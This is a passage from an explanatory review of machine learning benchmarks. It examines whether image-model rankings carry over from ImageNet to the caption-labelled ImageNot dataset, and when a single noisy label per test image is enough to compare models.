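| LAIONet | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| ImageNot | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Keeping the same classes could matter a good deal, because a model design that happened to suit ImageNet's many dog breeds would do well on any dataset with those classes, no matter how the photographs were collected.

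Other researchers had trained ImageNet designs from scratch on different classes before, but on much smaller datasets. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained 16 designs on each of 12 datasets, the largest with 75,750 training images. Designs with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better, but the correlation was only 0.55. It wasn't clear whether the correlation was weak because the classes were different or because the datasets were small. ImageNot has 1,000,000 training images, 13 times as many as the largest of those datasets, so a change in the order could no longer be explained by a small dataset.

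### From captions to 1,000 classes

ImageNot's images come from LAION-5B. A program chose the classes in eight steps:

1. Find every noun synset that occurs in LAION-5B's captions.
2. Remove synsets that coincide with an ImageNet class or share one of its names.
3. Drop synsets with too few image-text pairs.
4. Find the smallest part of the WordNet tree that contains all the remaining synsets, and keep only those at the ends of its branches.
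5. Drop synsets that a language classifier marks as "not safe for work".
6. Keep only captions that name a single class.
7. For each synset, measure how similar the best-matching captions are to its definition, and drop the synset if the average is below 0.82.
8. Rank the remaining synsets by this average and keep the top 1,000.

Step 4 means that no class can be an ancestor of another, which is also a rule in ImageNet. Step 6 prevents a picture of two objects from appearing in two classes.

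Steps 7 and 8 use LAIONet's method for words with several meanings, but Salaudeen and Hardt replaced CLIP's text encoder with RoBERTa. RoBERTa was trained only on text, so captions can't be selected for having pictures that look like ImageNet's.

ImageNot has 1,000 training images and 100 test images for each of its 1,000 classes, all chosen by caption similarity alone. That makes 1,000,000 training images, about 22% fewer than ImageNet, and 100,000 test images, twice as many as ImageNet's validation set. The average similarity between a caption and the definition of its class is 0.91. Each text model has its own similarity scale, so 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of the labels are right.

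A program selected ImageNot's classes, keeping the nouns that had plenty of captions and whose captions most resembled a dictionary definition. Salaudeen and Hardt call the classes arbitrary, but they are not a random sample of nouns. A word like "puma", which on the web mostly means a brand of shoe, would probably have failed at step 7. LAIONet had to include such words because its classes were fixed in advance, whereas ImageNot could drop them. ImageNot's labels are therefore probably cleaner than those of a web dataset whose builder needs particular classes, such as 200 species of bird, and can't replace the awkward ones with easier nouns.

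### How different the two datasets are

The two datasets have no class in common. The median depth of a class in the WordNet tree is 8 for ImageNot and 10 for ImageNet, so an ImageNot class is typically a broader category. ImageNet has tight clusters of near neighbours, such as its dog breeds, and the program did nothing to create such clusters in ImageNot.

The class lists are otherwise alike. The part of WordNet that contains ImageNot's classes has 1,877 synsets, compared with 1,860 for ImageNet's. The two parts are about equally dense and divide into groups to about the same degree. 23% of the synsets directly above the classes are the same.

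To see how different the images are, Salaudeen and Hardt trained a classifier to tell which of the two datasets an image came from. It was right 97.0% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier needs only one good clue. A picture of a spaniel, for example, is probably from ImageNet, since ImageNot has no class for spaniels. The result shows that ImageNot isn't just ImageNet with its classes renamed, but it can't show whether the photographs differ in ways that matter for comparing model designs.

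Accuracy is much lower on ImageNot. The best design gets about 60% there and about 85% on ImageNet. Guessing among 1,000 equally large classes would give 0.1%, so the designs clearly learn a great deal from ImageNot's unchecked labels.

Salaudeen and Hardt contradict themselves about which dataset has the more varied classes. They write that ImageNot's classes should be more diverse because they are broader, but in the next sentence they report measuring higher diversity within ImageNet's classes. Later they write that images of the same ImageNet class tend to be more alike than images of the same ImageNot class, which again makes ImageNot the more diverse. The sentence in favour of ImageNet is probably a slip. The plot it refers to is titled "Class Diversity", but its axis shows the average similarity between images in a class, so ImageNet's higher values mean lower diversity and are easy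 to misread.

Other evidence also suggests that ImageNot is more diverse than ImageNet. Shirali and Hardt found that, in most classes, images chosen by caption were less alike than ImageNet's images of the same class. ImageNot's images were also chosen by caption, and its classes are broader. Some of its extra variety is therefore real, but some probably comes from mislabelled images, which would also raise the measured diversity.

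### Nine designs trained from scratch

The nine designs, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, were milestones in image recognition. To measure their ImageNet accuracy, Salaudeen and Hardt used ready-made models from PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. Some of the designs are listed below, with their accuracies and billions of operations per image taken from PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*.

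| Design | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy relative to AlexNet | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-L | 85.8 | 1.52 | 56.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.4 | 1.49 | 34.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 1.43 | 17.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 1.39 | 11.5 |
| Inception V3 | 77.3 | 1.37 | 5.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 1.36 | 7.7 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 1.28 | 19.6 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 1.00 | 0.7 |

(VGG-19 scored 74.2% in the ImageNetV2 comparison. PyTorch offers two versions, and this is the older one, without a technique called batch normalisation.)

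A researcher who knows the ImageNet order can easily reproduce it by accident. Suppose ResNet-152 ranks below DenseNet-161 on the new dataset. This looks like a mistake, so the researcher, in good faith, tries more settings for ResNet-152 until it ranks higher. The order is then no longer evidence about the dataset.

Salaudeen and Hardt guarded against this by fixing the tuning rules in advance. In the 2024 version, they could adjust only the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), its schedule, and the weight decay, which keeps weights small. All designs shared one list of settings and got the same number of training runs. They could lengthen the list only if some design failed to train at all. For ImageNot, the list consisted of four learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.5, so each design got four training runs. The revised version also uses fixed rules but gives each design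 its own recipe, with 90 to 600 passes through the training data.

All nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, so Kendall's rank correlation is 1. A random ordering would have a 1 in 362,880 chance of matching.

The improvements over AlexNet were also nearly the same size on both datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt divided each design's accuracy by AlexNet's on the same dataset and fitted a straight line to the nine pairs of ratios. The slope was 1.01 and the correlation 0.99. A design that is 1.4 times as accurate as AlexNet on ImageNet is also about 1.4 times as accurate as AlexNet on ImageNot.

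The correlation of 0.99 adds less evidence than the identical order does. AlexNet has a ratio of exactly 1 on both datasets by definition, while the other models' ratios are all between about 1.3 and 1.5 in the table above. Because AlexNet is so far from the other models and matches exactly on both datasets, it raises the correlation.

### Equal gains in accuracy, unequal falls in errors

The match also depends on how one measures progress. Over the ten years of research from AlexNet to EfficientNetV2-L, accuracy rises from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to about 60% on ImageNot, a factor of about 1.5 on both. But the error rate falls by 65% on ImageNet (from 43% to 15%) and by only 33% on ImageNot (from 60% to 40%), about half as much.

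Label noise could produce exactly this pattern. Suppose a share η of the test images have wrong labels, and that no model ever guesses the wrong label that an image happens to have. A model that recognises a share a of the images correctly then has a measured accuracy of

measured accuracy = (1 − η) × a

Dividing one model's accuracy by another's cancels the factor (1 − η), so a model's accuracy relative to AlexNet's stays the same at any noise level. The ratio of their error rates does change with noise. Each wrong label counts as an error for every model, however good, so no error rate can fall below η.

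With η = 0.3, ImageNet's figures turn into ImageNot's almost exactly:

| | AlexNet (%) | EfficientNetV2-L (%) | Ratio | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 57 | 85 | 1.49 | 65% |
| ImageNet with 30% wrong labels (calculated) | 40 | 60 | 1.49 | 33% |
| ImageNot | about 40 | about 60 | 1.5 | 33% |

Wrong labels fit the results better than a uniform rise in difficulty does. In the model that Recht and colleagues used for ImageNetV2, a test set can be harder by the same amount for every classifier. Under this model, a rise in difficulty that lowers AlexNet's score from 57% to 40% would lower EfficientNetV2-L's from 85% to about 73%, but EfficientNetV2-L scored 60%.

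This does not measure ImageNot's label noise, though. Nobody has counted the wrong labels, and wrong labels in the training images also lower accuracy, perhaps by different amounts for different designs. Accuracy also depends on the training settings. In the 2024 version, which used simpler settings, the best design reached only about 50%. Salaudeen and Hardt reported in that version that each additional point of ImageNet accuracy corresponded to 0.46 points on ImageNot, which puts AlexNet at roughly 36% and the best design at about 1.4 times that, rather than 1.5. The order of the six designs was the same in both versions, so it seems more stable than the relative gains.

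Results on ImageNet itself are another reason not to rely on the relative gains between models. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study in which experts gave ImageNet's images every label that applied, and the gains shrank although the images had not changed.

### Sampling error, training runs and recipes

How certain is the order? With 100,000 test images, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of

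√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0015

or about 0.15 percentage points. Most of the designs differ by much more than that, so the choice of test images is not a serious source of doubt.

Training is another source of chance. A network starts from random weights and sees the images in random order, so two runs of the same design end with slightly different accuracies. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) changed only the random seed, the number that fixes these random choices, and found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points on ImageNet and a gap of about 0.5 points between the best and worst runs. Those runs all started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer. Runs from scratch start with random weights in every layer, so their accuracies probably vary more.

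Accuracy varies more between training runs on small datasets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 94.42% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, with some seeds above 95% and some pairs of runs more than a percentage point apart. Much of this variation is luck with particular test images. When the networks had trained to convergence, the spread was about what you would expect if each network's errors on different images were independent. Such luck averages out in a large test set, and ImageNot's is ten times the size of CIFAR-10's.

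Differences of a few tenths of a point matter only for models with similar accuracy, such as Inception V3 and DenseNet-161, which are 0.16 points apart on ImageNet. If ImageNot shrinks every gap by 30%, as in the calculation above, the expected difference there is 0.11 points, which is less than the sampling error alone. Their order could easily have been reversed, so the fact that it matches on both datasets is weak evidence that rankings carry over. PyTorch's guide *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes three to five runs per setting as standard practice. Salaudeen and Hardt report repeated runs only for CIFAR-10, so we don't know how much each design's accuracy varies from run to run on ImageNot.

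The training recipe can affect accuracy far more than the seed does. The developers of PyTorch retrained ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, changing only the recipe. They made 600 passes over the training images instead of 90, used stronger random distortion of the images, and added several other refinements. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.9%, a gain about as large as the gap between VGG-19 and DenseNet-161. The same recipe takes ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 82.3%, according to PyTorch's developers. That would put it above ViT-B/16, which scores 81.1%, and change the ImageNet order that ImageNot is supposed to match.

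So the order ranks designs together with their training recipes. If newer designs come with better recipes on both datasets, the order may stay the same partly for that reason. In the 2024 version, all six designs had the same short list of settings on ImageNot, without the extra refinements that the newest ones had on ImageNet. They still came out in the same order, so recipes can't be the whole explanation for those six. But that version did not include Inception V3 or ViT-B/16, the designs in the two most doubtful comparisons.

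### Mostly easy comparisons

The nine designs are famous because each was a clear advance, and clear advances are easy to rank. AlexNet trails VGG-19 by 16 points on ImageNet. The designs also differ greatly in size. EfficientNetV2-L does about 79 times as much computation per image as AlexNet, and the two best designs in the table are also the two most expensive. Part of what carries over from ImageNet to ImageNot may simply be that bigger networks do better when there are a million images to learn from. (VGG-19 is an exception, since it costs more than ResNet-152 and does worse.)

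In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann ran a much harder version of the comparison. They drew 500 designs at random from one broad family, all requiring nearly the same amount of computation (0.36 to 0.4 billion operations), and trained each from scratch on several datasets. The designs' errors on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were slightly negatively correlated. The milestone designs, by contrast, largely keep their ImageNet order on CIFAR-10.

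The two results don't conflict, because they concern different choices. ImageNet, ImageNot and CIFAR-10 all rank ConvNeXt and AlexNet in the same order, but they may rank two unfamiliar designs that use equal compute differently. Most everyday decisions in model development are of the second kind, and ImageNot hasn't been tested on them.

### Altered images

Salaudeen and Hardt also checked whether the order holds when they alter the test images. They used the original version of each test set and 16 altered ones, two of which adjust sharpness. Other changes include blurring, rotation, greyscale and inverted colours. Average accuracy across all 17 versions was lower than on the original images, but the designs kept their order on both datasets.

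The order was less stable under individual alterations, especially on ImageNot. In the 2024 version, Salaudeen and Hardt suspected that this was because they had tuned the ImageNot models so little. Label noise is another possible reason, since it narrows the gaps between designs, so a smaller disturbance can change their order. The 17 sets of altered images all come from the same 100,000 test images, so they are not independent confirmations of the order, though they do show that it isn't tied to sharp, upright pictures.

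### CIFAR-10 and the value of ImageNot for training

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of things like frogs, ships and trucks, each only 32 pixels wide. Salaudeen and Hardt used it in three ways. They trained each design on it from scratch. They fine-tuned models, starting with weights learned on ImageNet or ImageNot and continuing to train all the weights on CIFAR-10. They also froze the learned weights and trained only the last layer on CIFAR-10, which shows how useful the network's already learned features are.

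Models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 ranged in accuracy from 89% for AlexNet to 95% for ConvNeXt-Large. Their order differed from ImageNet's only between designs whose error bars overlapped over three runs. For instance, ConvNeXt-Large came out slightly ahead of EfficientNetV2-L. Salaudeen and Hardt describe the order as preserved up to error, but one could equally say that three runs on CIFAR-10 can't separate the best designs.

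CIFAR-10 again shows that the size of an improvement depends on how it is measured. Accuracy there rises by a factor of only 1.07, while errors fall by 55%, from 11% to 5%. On ImageNot, accuracy rises by a factor of 1.5 and errors fall by 33%. We therefore shouldn't expect the match in relative accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNot to hold for other datasets.

CIFAR-10 isn't a fresh test for these designs either. Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that researchers often tried designs on CIFAR-10 before scaling them up to ImageNet. Designs that did badly on CIFAR-10 may never have reached ImageNet.

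After fine-tuning, the order again held, except among designs with overlapping error bars, whether the models were first trained on ImageNet or ImageNot. With frozen features, designs that were more accurate on ImageNet also tended to be more accurate on CIFAR-10. But ImageNet remained the better training set. ImageNot's features gave noisier results, which Salaudeen and Hardt attribute to its noisy labels.

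That may be right, but the two datasets' models also learned from different classes. CIFAR-10 includes dogs, cats, birds and frogs, and ImageNet has many pictures of these. ImageNot had to leave out every ImageNet class, so its models learned from fewer pictures of the things in the test. A comparison on CIFAR-10 therefore favours ImageNet even if the two datasets' labels are equally good.

The models' training also differed. The ImageNet models were ready-made ones from PyTorch that had been tuned long and carefully, while the ImageNot models had no such tuning. Kornblith and colleagues found that frozen features are very sensitive to how a model is trained. When they trained all 16 of their designs on ImageNet with the same settings, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with average accuracy on the 12 other datasets. When they used publicly available models instead, the correlation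 was low and not statistically significant. Some common settings had raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the features much worse for other datasets. For one family of designs, the choice of settings mattered about as much as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 designs.

Fine-tuning is much less sensitive, so it gives a fairer comparison of ImageNet and ImageNot as training data. Even with fine-tuning, one small dataset of everyday objects is a narrow basis for judging how useful ImageNot is.

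### What elimination can and can't establish

Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that ImageNet has little special about it beyond scale and diversity. They argue by elimination, because they changed the classes, the source and the labelling, and the order of models stayed the same.

The experiment provides one counterexample, which is enough to show that this order of designs doesn't depend on ImageNet's particular classes or its workers' votes. But Salaudeen and Hardt matched ImageNet's scale and never varied it. They did not train the nine designs on a version of ImageNot with 100 classes, or on one with 50 images per class, and they did not build a dataset of the same size with very uniform images. If the order had also survived on a small dataset, that would have shown that it doesn't depend on scale, and a uniform dataset could have shown the same for diversity.

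ImageNot and ImageNet have more in common than the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* suggests when it describes ImageNot as "matching only its scale and number of classes". Both use WordNet nouns as classes, with no class inside another. Both have classes of equal or nearly equal size, although LAIONet's class sizes show that some things are much more common on the web than others. Both consist largely of pictures that people thought worth putting online, unlike X-rays or security camera images. Researchers also trained the model designs on ImageNot with recipes that had been developed on ImageNet.

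CLIP also links ImageNot to ImageNet, though less directly, because it was used to filter LAION-5B and was trained partly on the results of searches for WordNet's synsets. Salaudeen and Hardt point out that LAION-5B is so large that its images need not resemble ImageNet's. This addresses the concern about similar images, but not the one about labels. CLIP had already done part of the checking that ImageNet's workers did by removing pairs whose image and text matched badly, so ImageNot isn't raw web data even though it has no human labels.

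Tuggener and colleagues did vary scale. They cut ImageNet down to 100, 10, 5 and 2 randomly chosen classes and trained their 500 designs on each version. With 100 classes, the designs' errors still correlated extremely strongly with their errors on the full dataset. The correlation weakened as the number of classes fell, and almost disappeared with two. Removing classes also removes images, so they ran a control experiment to separate the two effects, and concluded that the number of classes matters apart from the number of images.

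Kornblith and colleagues found a similar pattern with the number of images. When they trained models from scratch, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images and 0.29 on the seven smaller ones. The 0.86 may understate the agreement, because their designs all had ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8%, a much narrower range than that of the nine designs in ImageNot.

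These results support the idea that scale matters, but they also suggest that a benchmark doesn't need to be as large as ImageNet. A tenth of the classes was enough to keep the order of 500 similar designs, and datasets of 20,000 to 76,000 images kept much of the order of 16 designs. The results don't show that scale is enough, since the order doesn't hold on some specialised datasets for reasons that size alone may not explain. There is even less direct evidence that diversity matters, because none of these experiments varied it alone.

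### Would the field have found the same designs?

Salaudeen and Hardt go further and conclude from the matching order that research might have taken much the same course if ImageNot had been the benchmark of the 2010s. The experiment supports only half of this. Every design it tested had succeeded on ImageNet and also improved results on ImageNot, so researchers working with ImageNot would have recognised these designs as advances if someone had proposed them.

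We don't know which designs researchers would have proposed if they had worked on ImageNot. They tried many ideas on ImageNet and dropped those that failed. Some of these might have done well on ImageNot, but the experiment can't include them because they never became milestones. Researchers might also have dropped designs that succeeded on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt report that designs made for ImageNet do not readily train well on ImageNot without adjustment. They knew that ResNet was a good design and kept going until it trained, but someone who had just invented it might have given up.

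Progress would also have been harder to see on ImageNot. EfficientNetV2-L beats AlexNet by 29 points on ImageNet, but by about 20 on ImageNot. A typical one-point improvement on ImageNet would have been about 0.7 points on ImageNot, with the same variation between training runs. Researchers would have needed more runs to confirm small advances, at a time when a single run could take days or weeks.

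Salaudeen and Hardt use ImageNot to test ImageNet and don't propose it as a replacement. They leave open how closely a benchmark has to resemble the images that models are used on, and they accept that accuracy on a well-made dataset is still worth knowing. They advise that benchmarks may not need clean labels, provided the noise is unbiased, so that wrong labels don't help some model designs more than others. ImageNot's own noise is unlikely to be purely random. When one caption uses a word in the wrong sense, many others probably do too, which gives a whole group of images the same wrong label. A network can learn that mistake from the training images and then be marked correct for repeating it on the test.

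## Noisy test labels: when one unchecked label per image is enough

Nobody knows how many of ImageNot's test labels are wrong, yet the nine designs rank in the same order on them as on ImageNet. This can happen because labels don't have to be as accurate to find the better of two models as they do to measure how good either one is. For tests with two possible answers, *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that someone comparing models on a fixed budget should usually buy one unchecked label for each of many images, rather than several votes on each of a few. The proof has conditions, and the studies that relabelled ImageNet suggest that real labelling errors don't always meet them.

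### How the order survives wrong labels

Suppose two models classify photographs by whether they show a dog. When the models give the same answer for an image, they are both right or both wrong, so the label can't change the difference between their scores. Only images on which they disagree can change that difference. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one model is right on each of those images.

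Suppose only the better model is right on 6% of the images, only the worse model is right on 4%, and each label has an 80% chance of being correct. The true gap is 2 points. On the 6%, a correct label favors the better model and a wrong label favors the worse one, so the better model gains a net 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.6 points on average. On the 4%, the worse model gains a net 2.4 points in the same way. The expected measured gap is therefore 3.6 − 2.4 = 1.2 points instead of 2.

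In general, labels with accuracy q multiply the gap by 2q − 1, which is 0.6 here. The gap shrinks but keeps its sign if q is above one half, so a large enough test will still show which model is better. The scores themselves are badly wrong, though. A model that is truly right 90% of the time would score only 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74%.

### One label each, or a vote on fewer images

Dorner and Hardt ask how to spend a budget of k labels. A researcher can collect m labels per image, with m an odd number, and use the majority answer, but then the budget covers only k/m images. If each label is independently correct with probability q, a majority of three is correct with probability

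q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

which is 0.896 for q = 0.8. Three votes cut the error rate by almost half, but the test set is a third of the size.

The expected gap is proportional to 2q − 1, with q now the accuracy of the final label. The chance variation in the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of images. Multiplying 2q − 1 by that square root therefore shows how clearly the gap stands out from the noise. With 3,000 labels and the two models above, the options compare as follows:

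| Votes per image | Images | Accuracy of final label | 2q − 1 | (2q − 1) × √images | Chance that the better model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 80.0% | 0.600 | 32.9 | 98% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 89.6% | 0.792 | 25.0 | 94% |
| 5 | 600 | 94.2% | 0.884 | 21.7 | 90% |

The chances in the last column are approximate. One label per image clearly works better than three. Even if three votes always gave the correct label, 1,000 images would reach 31.6, slightly less than 3,000 images reach with one label in five wrong.

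Dorner and Hardt proved more generally that, if the budget is large enough, one label per image gives the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers, whatever their accuracies and for any q above one half.

The advantage is larger when there are many models to compare. Suppose the best model leads the others by 10 percentage points, and both the other models and the labels are 75% accurate. Dorner and Hardt calculate that 1,500 images with one label each are then enough to pick the best of more than 17 models with 95% certainty.

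### Why the single label wins

Taking three votes per image multiplies 2q − 1 by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is 1.32 at q = 0.8 and never more than 1.5. Having three times as many images multiplies the square root of the number of images by 1.73. The gain from three votes is therefore smaller at every value of q, and Dorner and Hardt show that the same is true of five, seven or any larger number.

This comparison is not yet a proof, because it rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which only gives an upper limit on the probability that the better model fails to win. That limit might be closer to the true probability for one way of using the budget than for the other. Dorner and Hardt therefore use Cramér's theorem, a result about very unlikely outcomes in large samples, to find the actual rate at which the probability falls.

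They score each image +1 if the label favours the better model, −1 if it favours the worse one, and 0 if the models agree. Call the probabilities of these three results x, y and z. Over n images, the probability that the better model fails to come out ahead shrinks at roughly the rate of

(2√(xy) + z)ⁿ

With single labels in the example, x is 0.056, y is 0.044 and z is 0.9, so the number in brackets is 0.99928. With three votes per image, it is 0.99874. An image with three votes is therefore about 1.75 times as effective at ruling out a mistake as an image with one label, but it needs three times as many labels.

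For the general proof, Dorner and Hardt start at q = 0.5, where every label is a coin toss. A majority vote over such labels is also a coin toss, so neither approach can find the better model. They then show that the advantage of single labels grows as q rises from 0.5.

The theorem covers only budgets above an unspecified size. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that single labels are best for small budgets too. They calculated the probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, some with only a handful of images, and found no exception beyond what rounding errors could explain.

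### When wrong labels help the worse model

So far the labels have been equally accurate on both groups of disagreements. Now suppose they are 70% accurate on the images that only the better model gets right, and 90% accurate on the images that only the worse model gets right. The expected gap becomes

0.4 × 6 − 0.8 × 4 = −0.8 points

and the worse model takes the lead. More data can't repair this. With 3,000 images the better model still has about an 8% chance of coming out ahead, and with 30,000 it has practically none.

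Dorner and Hardt therefore require labels to be at least as accurate on the images only the better model gets right as on the images only the worse model gets right. They expect this condition to hold in most cases. Images that a good model gets wrong are often hard, and annotators make more mistakes on hard images too, so the labels tend to be least accurate where only the worse model is right. The condition can fail if the worse model has learned the same mistakes that are in the labels, for instance because its training data included part of the test set.

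Voting can help in such cases. In the example, three votes per image reduce the worse model's lead to 0.4 points, and five votes put the better model ahead by 0.1. But single labels can still be better when the condition fails, because a small difference in label accuracy may not be enough to reverse the order. In Dorner and Hardt's calculations, they were better in two-thirds of such cases.

Even within one group, some images are harder to label than others, and voting helps less when the errors fall mostly on a few hard images. The theorem therefore also requires that voting doesn't improve the labels much more on the better model's images than on the worse model's.

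### Checking the disagreements by hand

A researcher can test for this problem cheaply, because only the images on which the models disagree need checking. Suppose two models disagree on 2,000 of 20,000 test images, and the researcher carefully labels 200 of those 2,000, chosen at random. If the better model is right on 60% of them, as in the example, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

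so the result is almost three standard errors above one half. A random sample of the whole test set would need 2,000 images to include as many disagreements. The same 200 labels also show whether the original ones are less accurate where one model is right than where the other is.

This shortcut works for accuracy but not for every score. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, made 108 comparisons between trained models on nine datasets. Labels for the examples where the two models disagreed were enough to settle every comparison by accuracy, but none by a score that penalises confident errors more than hesitant ones. Two models can give identical answers and still differ on that score, because one may be more confident when it is wrong.

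### Where the theorem stops

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Dorner and Hardt leave tests with more than two classes as an open problem. If wrong labels were scattered evenly over the other 999 classes, single labels would do better than in the two-class case. A wrong label would almost never match either model's answer, so it would count as an error for both and leave the gap between their scores unchanged. Of 3,000 images with 80% accurate labels, about 2,400 would be useful, compared with at most 1,000 if the same number of labels were used for three votes per image. But annotators mostly confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier, and models confuse them too, so a wrong label can match a model's wrong answer.

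The theorem also assumes that unlabelled images cost almost nothing. That is true of web photographs but not of scans of patients with a rare disease. If labels are 80% accurate, a majority vote over three labels per image is better than a single label once an image costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label.

Other tests have no single correct answer. For example, a model may have to predict how offensive people find a comment and be scored by its average distance from the mean human rating. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports simulations in which adding ratings per item helped more than adding items for this kind of score, while adding items helped more for a score that counts wins item by item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also accounts for the habits of individual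 raters, which raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset.

Even given the theorem, ImageNet's creators had good reason to pay for repeated votes. Their workers voted on whether a photograph should enter the dataset at all, and only about one candidate in ten matched its proposed label. Out of 100 candidates, one vote per image, correct 80% of the time, would accept 8 of the 10 good ones and 18 of the 90 bad ones, so fewer than a third of the accepted images would have a correct label.

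### Random and systematic errors

An error is random if a second annotator would probably not repeat it, and systematic if most annotators would. Voting among annotators removes random errors but not systematic ones. Dorner and Hardt assume that every image has a better than even chance of getting a correct label, which rules out systematic errors. They recommend improving the instructions and the choice of annotators until the assumption holds.

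ImageNot doesn't meet that assumption. When its program reads a brand name as an animal, rerunning the program gives the same wrong label. This is another reason, besides the number of classes, that the theorem doesn't directly cover ImageNot.

Models can also score higher on ImageNot by learning its systematic labelling errors, since the training and test labels share them. This exaggerates the gap between two models without changing their order if the better one gains more, but it may reverse the order if the worse one does. The newer designs are probably better than AlexNet at learning such patterns, so wrong labels may have helped keep the designs in the same order as on ImageNet. Checking a sample of the images on which designs next to each other in the ranking disagree would show whether this happened.

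Systematic label errors have changed the ranking of models on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels and found that the errors were unevenly distributed. The correction substantially changed the order of the models on F1, POPE's main score. F1 combines how many of the objects a model finds with how often its "yes" is right. Two versions of InternVL2.5 fell from near the top to the bottom.

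### Images with several valid labels

Much of ImageNet's label noise comes from images that show more than one object. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, studied 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. They collected possible labels from the top five guesses of ten models and asked workers which of these applied to each image. Other workers then compared the plausible labels side by side and chose among them, which ImageNet's original workers could not do.

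More than a fifth of the images, 2,156 in all, contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was something other than the labelled one. Models scored over 10 points lower on images with several objects than on the rest, but the difference almost vanished when Tsipras and colleagues accepted any object in the picture as a correct answer.

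Models still guessed ImageNet's label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, pictures of a "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often also show a military uniform. The search engine found these pictures under "pickelhaube", so that is their label, although the uniform is often more prominent. A model can learn to answer "pickelhaube" whenever both are present. This raises its score but doesn't mean it recognises helmets or uniforms any better.

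*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect. Pictures of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that chose at random among the valid labels would get about 30% on the "desktop computer" class. VGG-16, an older network, got 60%, and one of the best models of 2020 got 71%.

Shankar and colleagues (2020) had 20,000 of the 50,000 validation images relabelled. They found that roughly 20% had more than one valid label, according to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), which extends their work with a panel of experts. Their scoring method, described in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), leaves out problematic images and accepts any label that reviewers judged correct or could not rule out.

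*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the accuracy that models lose on ImageNetV2 to images that fit several labels, which it finds are more common there than in ImageNet. The models' answers on these images are often valid but don't match the one label scored as correct.

### What new labels did to the order

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set. They began with 19 models to suggest labels, then kept six whose suggestions covered nearly all the labels that experts had chosen. If all six models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without checking. Five people reviewed each of the remaining 24,889 images. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left the other 3,163 with no valid label.

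They then rescored 30 models, counting an answer as correct if it matched any of an image's new labels. Recent progress looked much smaller on the new labels. In the weaker half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 in the stronger half. Measured against the new labels, the two best single models were slightly more accurate than ImageNet's own labels, which scored 90.0%.

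The ranking of the 30 models hardly changed, though the paper puts little emphasis on this. Only two of the 435 pairs of models switched order. On the old labels, the two models in each pair had been 0.1 points apart in one case and 0.5 in the other.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for outright mistakes by using a ResNet-50 to flag 5,440 validation images whose labels looked wrong and asking five workers about each. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors, about 6% of the validation set. Northcutt and colleagues put the true figure closer to 20%, including images with several valid labels, an estimate based on a later expert review of a sample that included unflagged images.

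Removing the errors left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. But the ranking nearly reversed on the 1,428 images for which most workers agreed on a different label. On those images, the large network NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that larger models had learned to reproduce ImageNet's systematic mistakes.

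To see how common mislabelled images would have to be to change the models' ranking, they removed correctly labelled images at random and scored the models on the rest using corrected labels. The share of originally mislabelled images started at 2.9%, and ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 when it reached 9%. At that point, ResNet-18's lead on these images must have been about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the others, so the ranking of two models that are far apart would change only if such images were much more common.

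The reversal is probably exaggerated, because a ResNet-50 had suggested the corrected labels. Models that make similar predictions, such as other ResNets, have an advantage on these images, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it matters for Dorner and Hardt's condition, because a small model that is truly better than a large one could score lower if the large one reproduced more of the labels' mistakes.

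### Relabelling in 2025 and 2026

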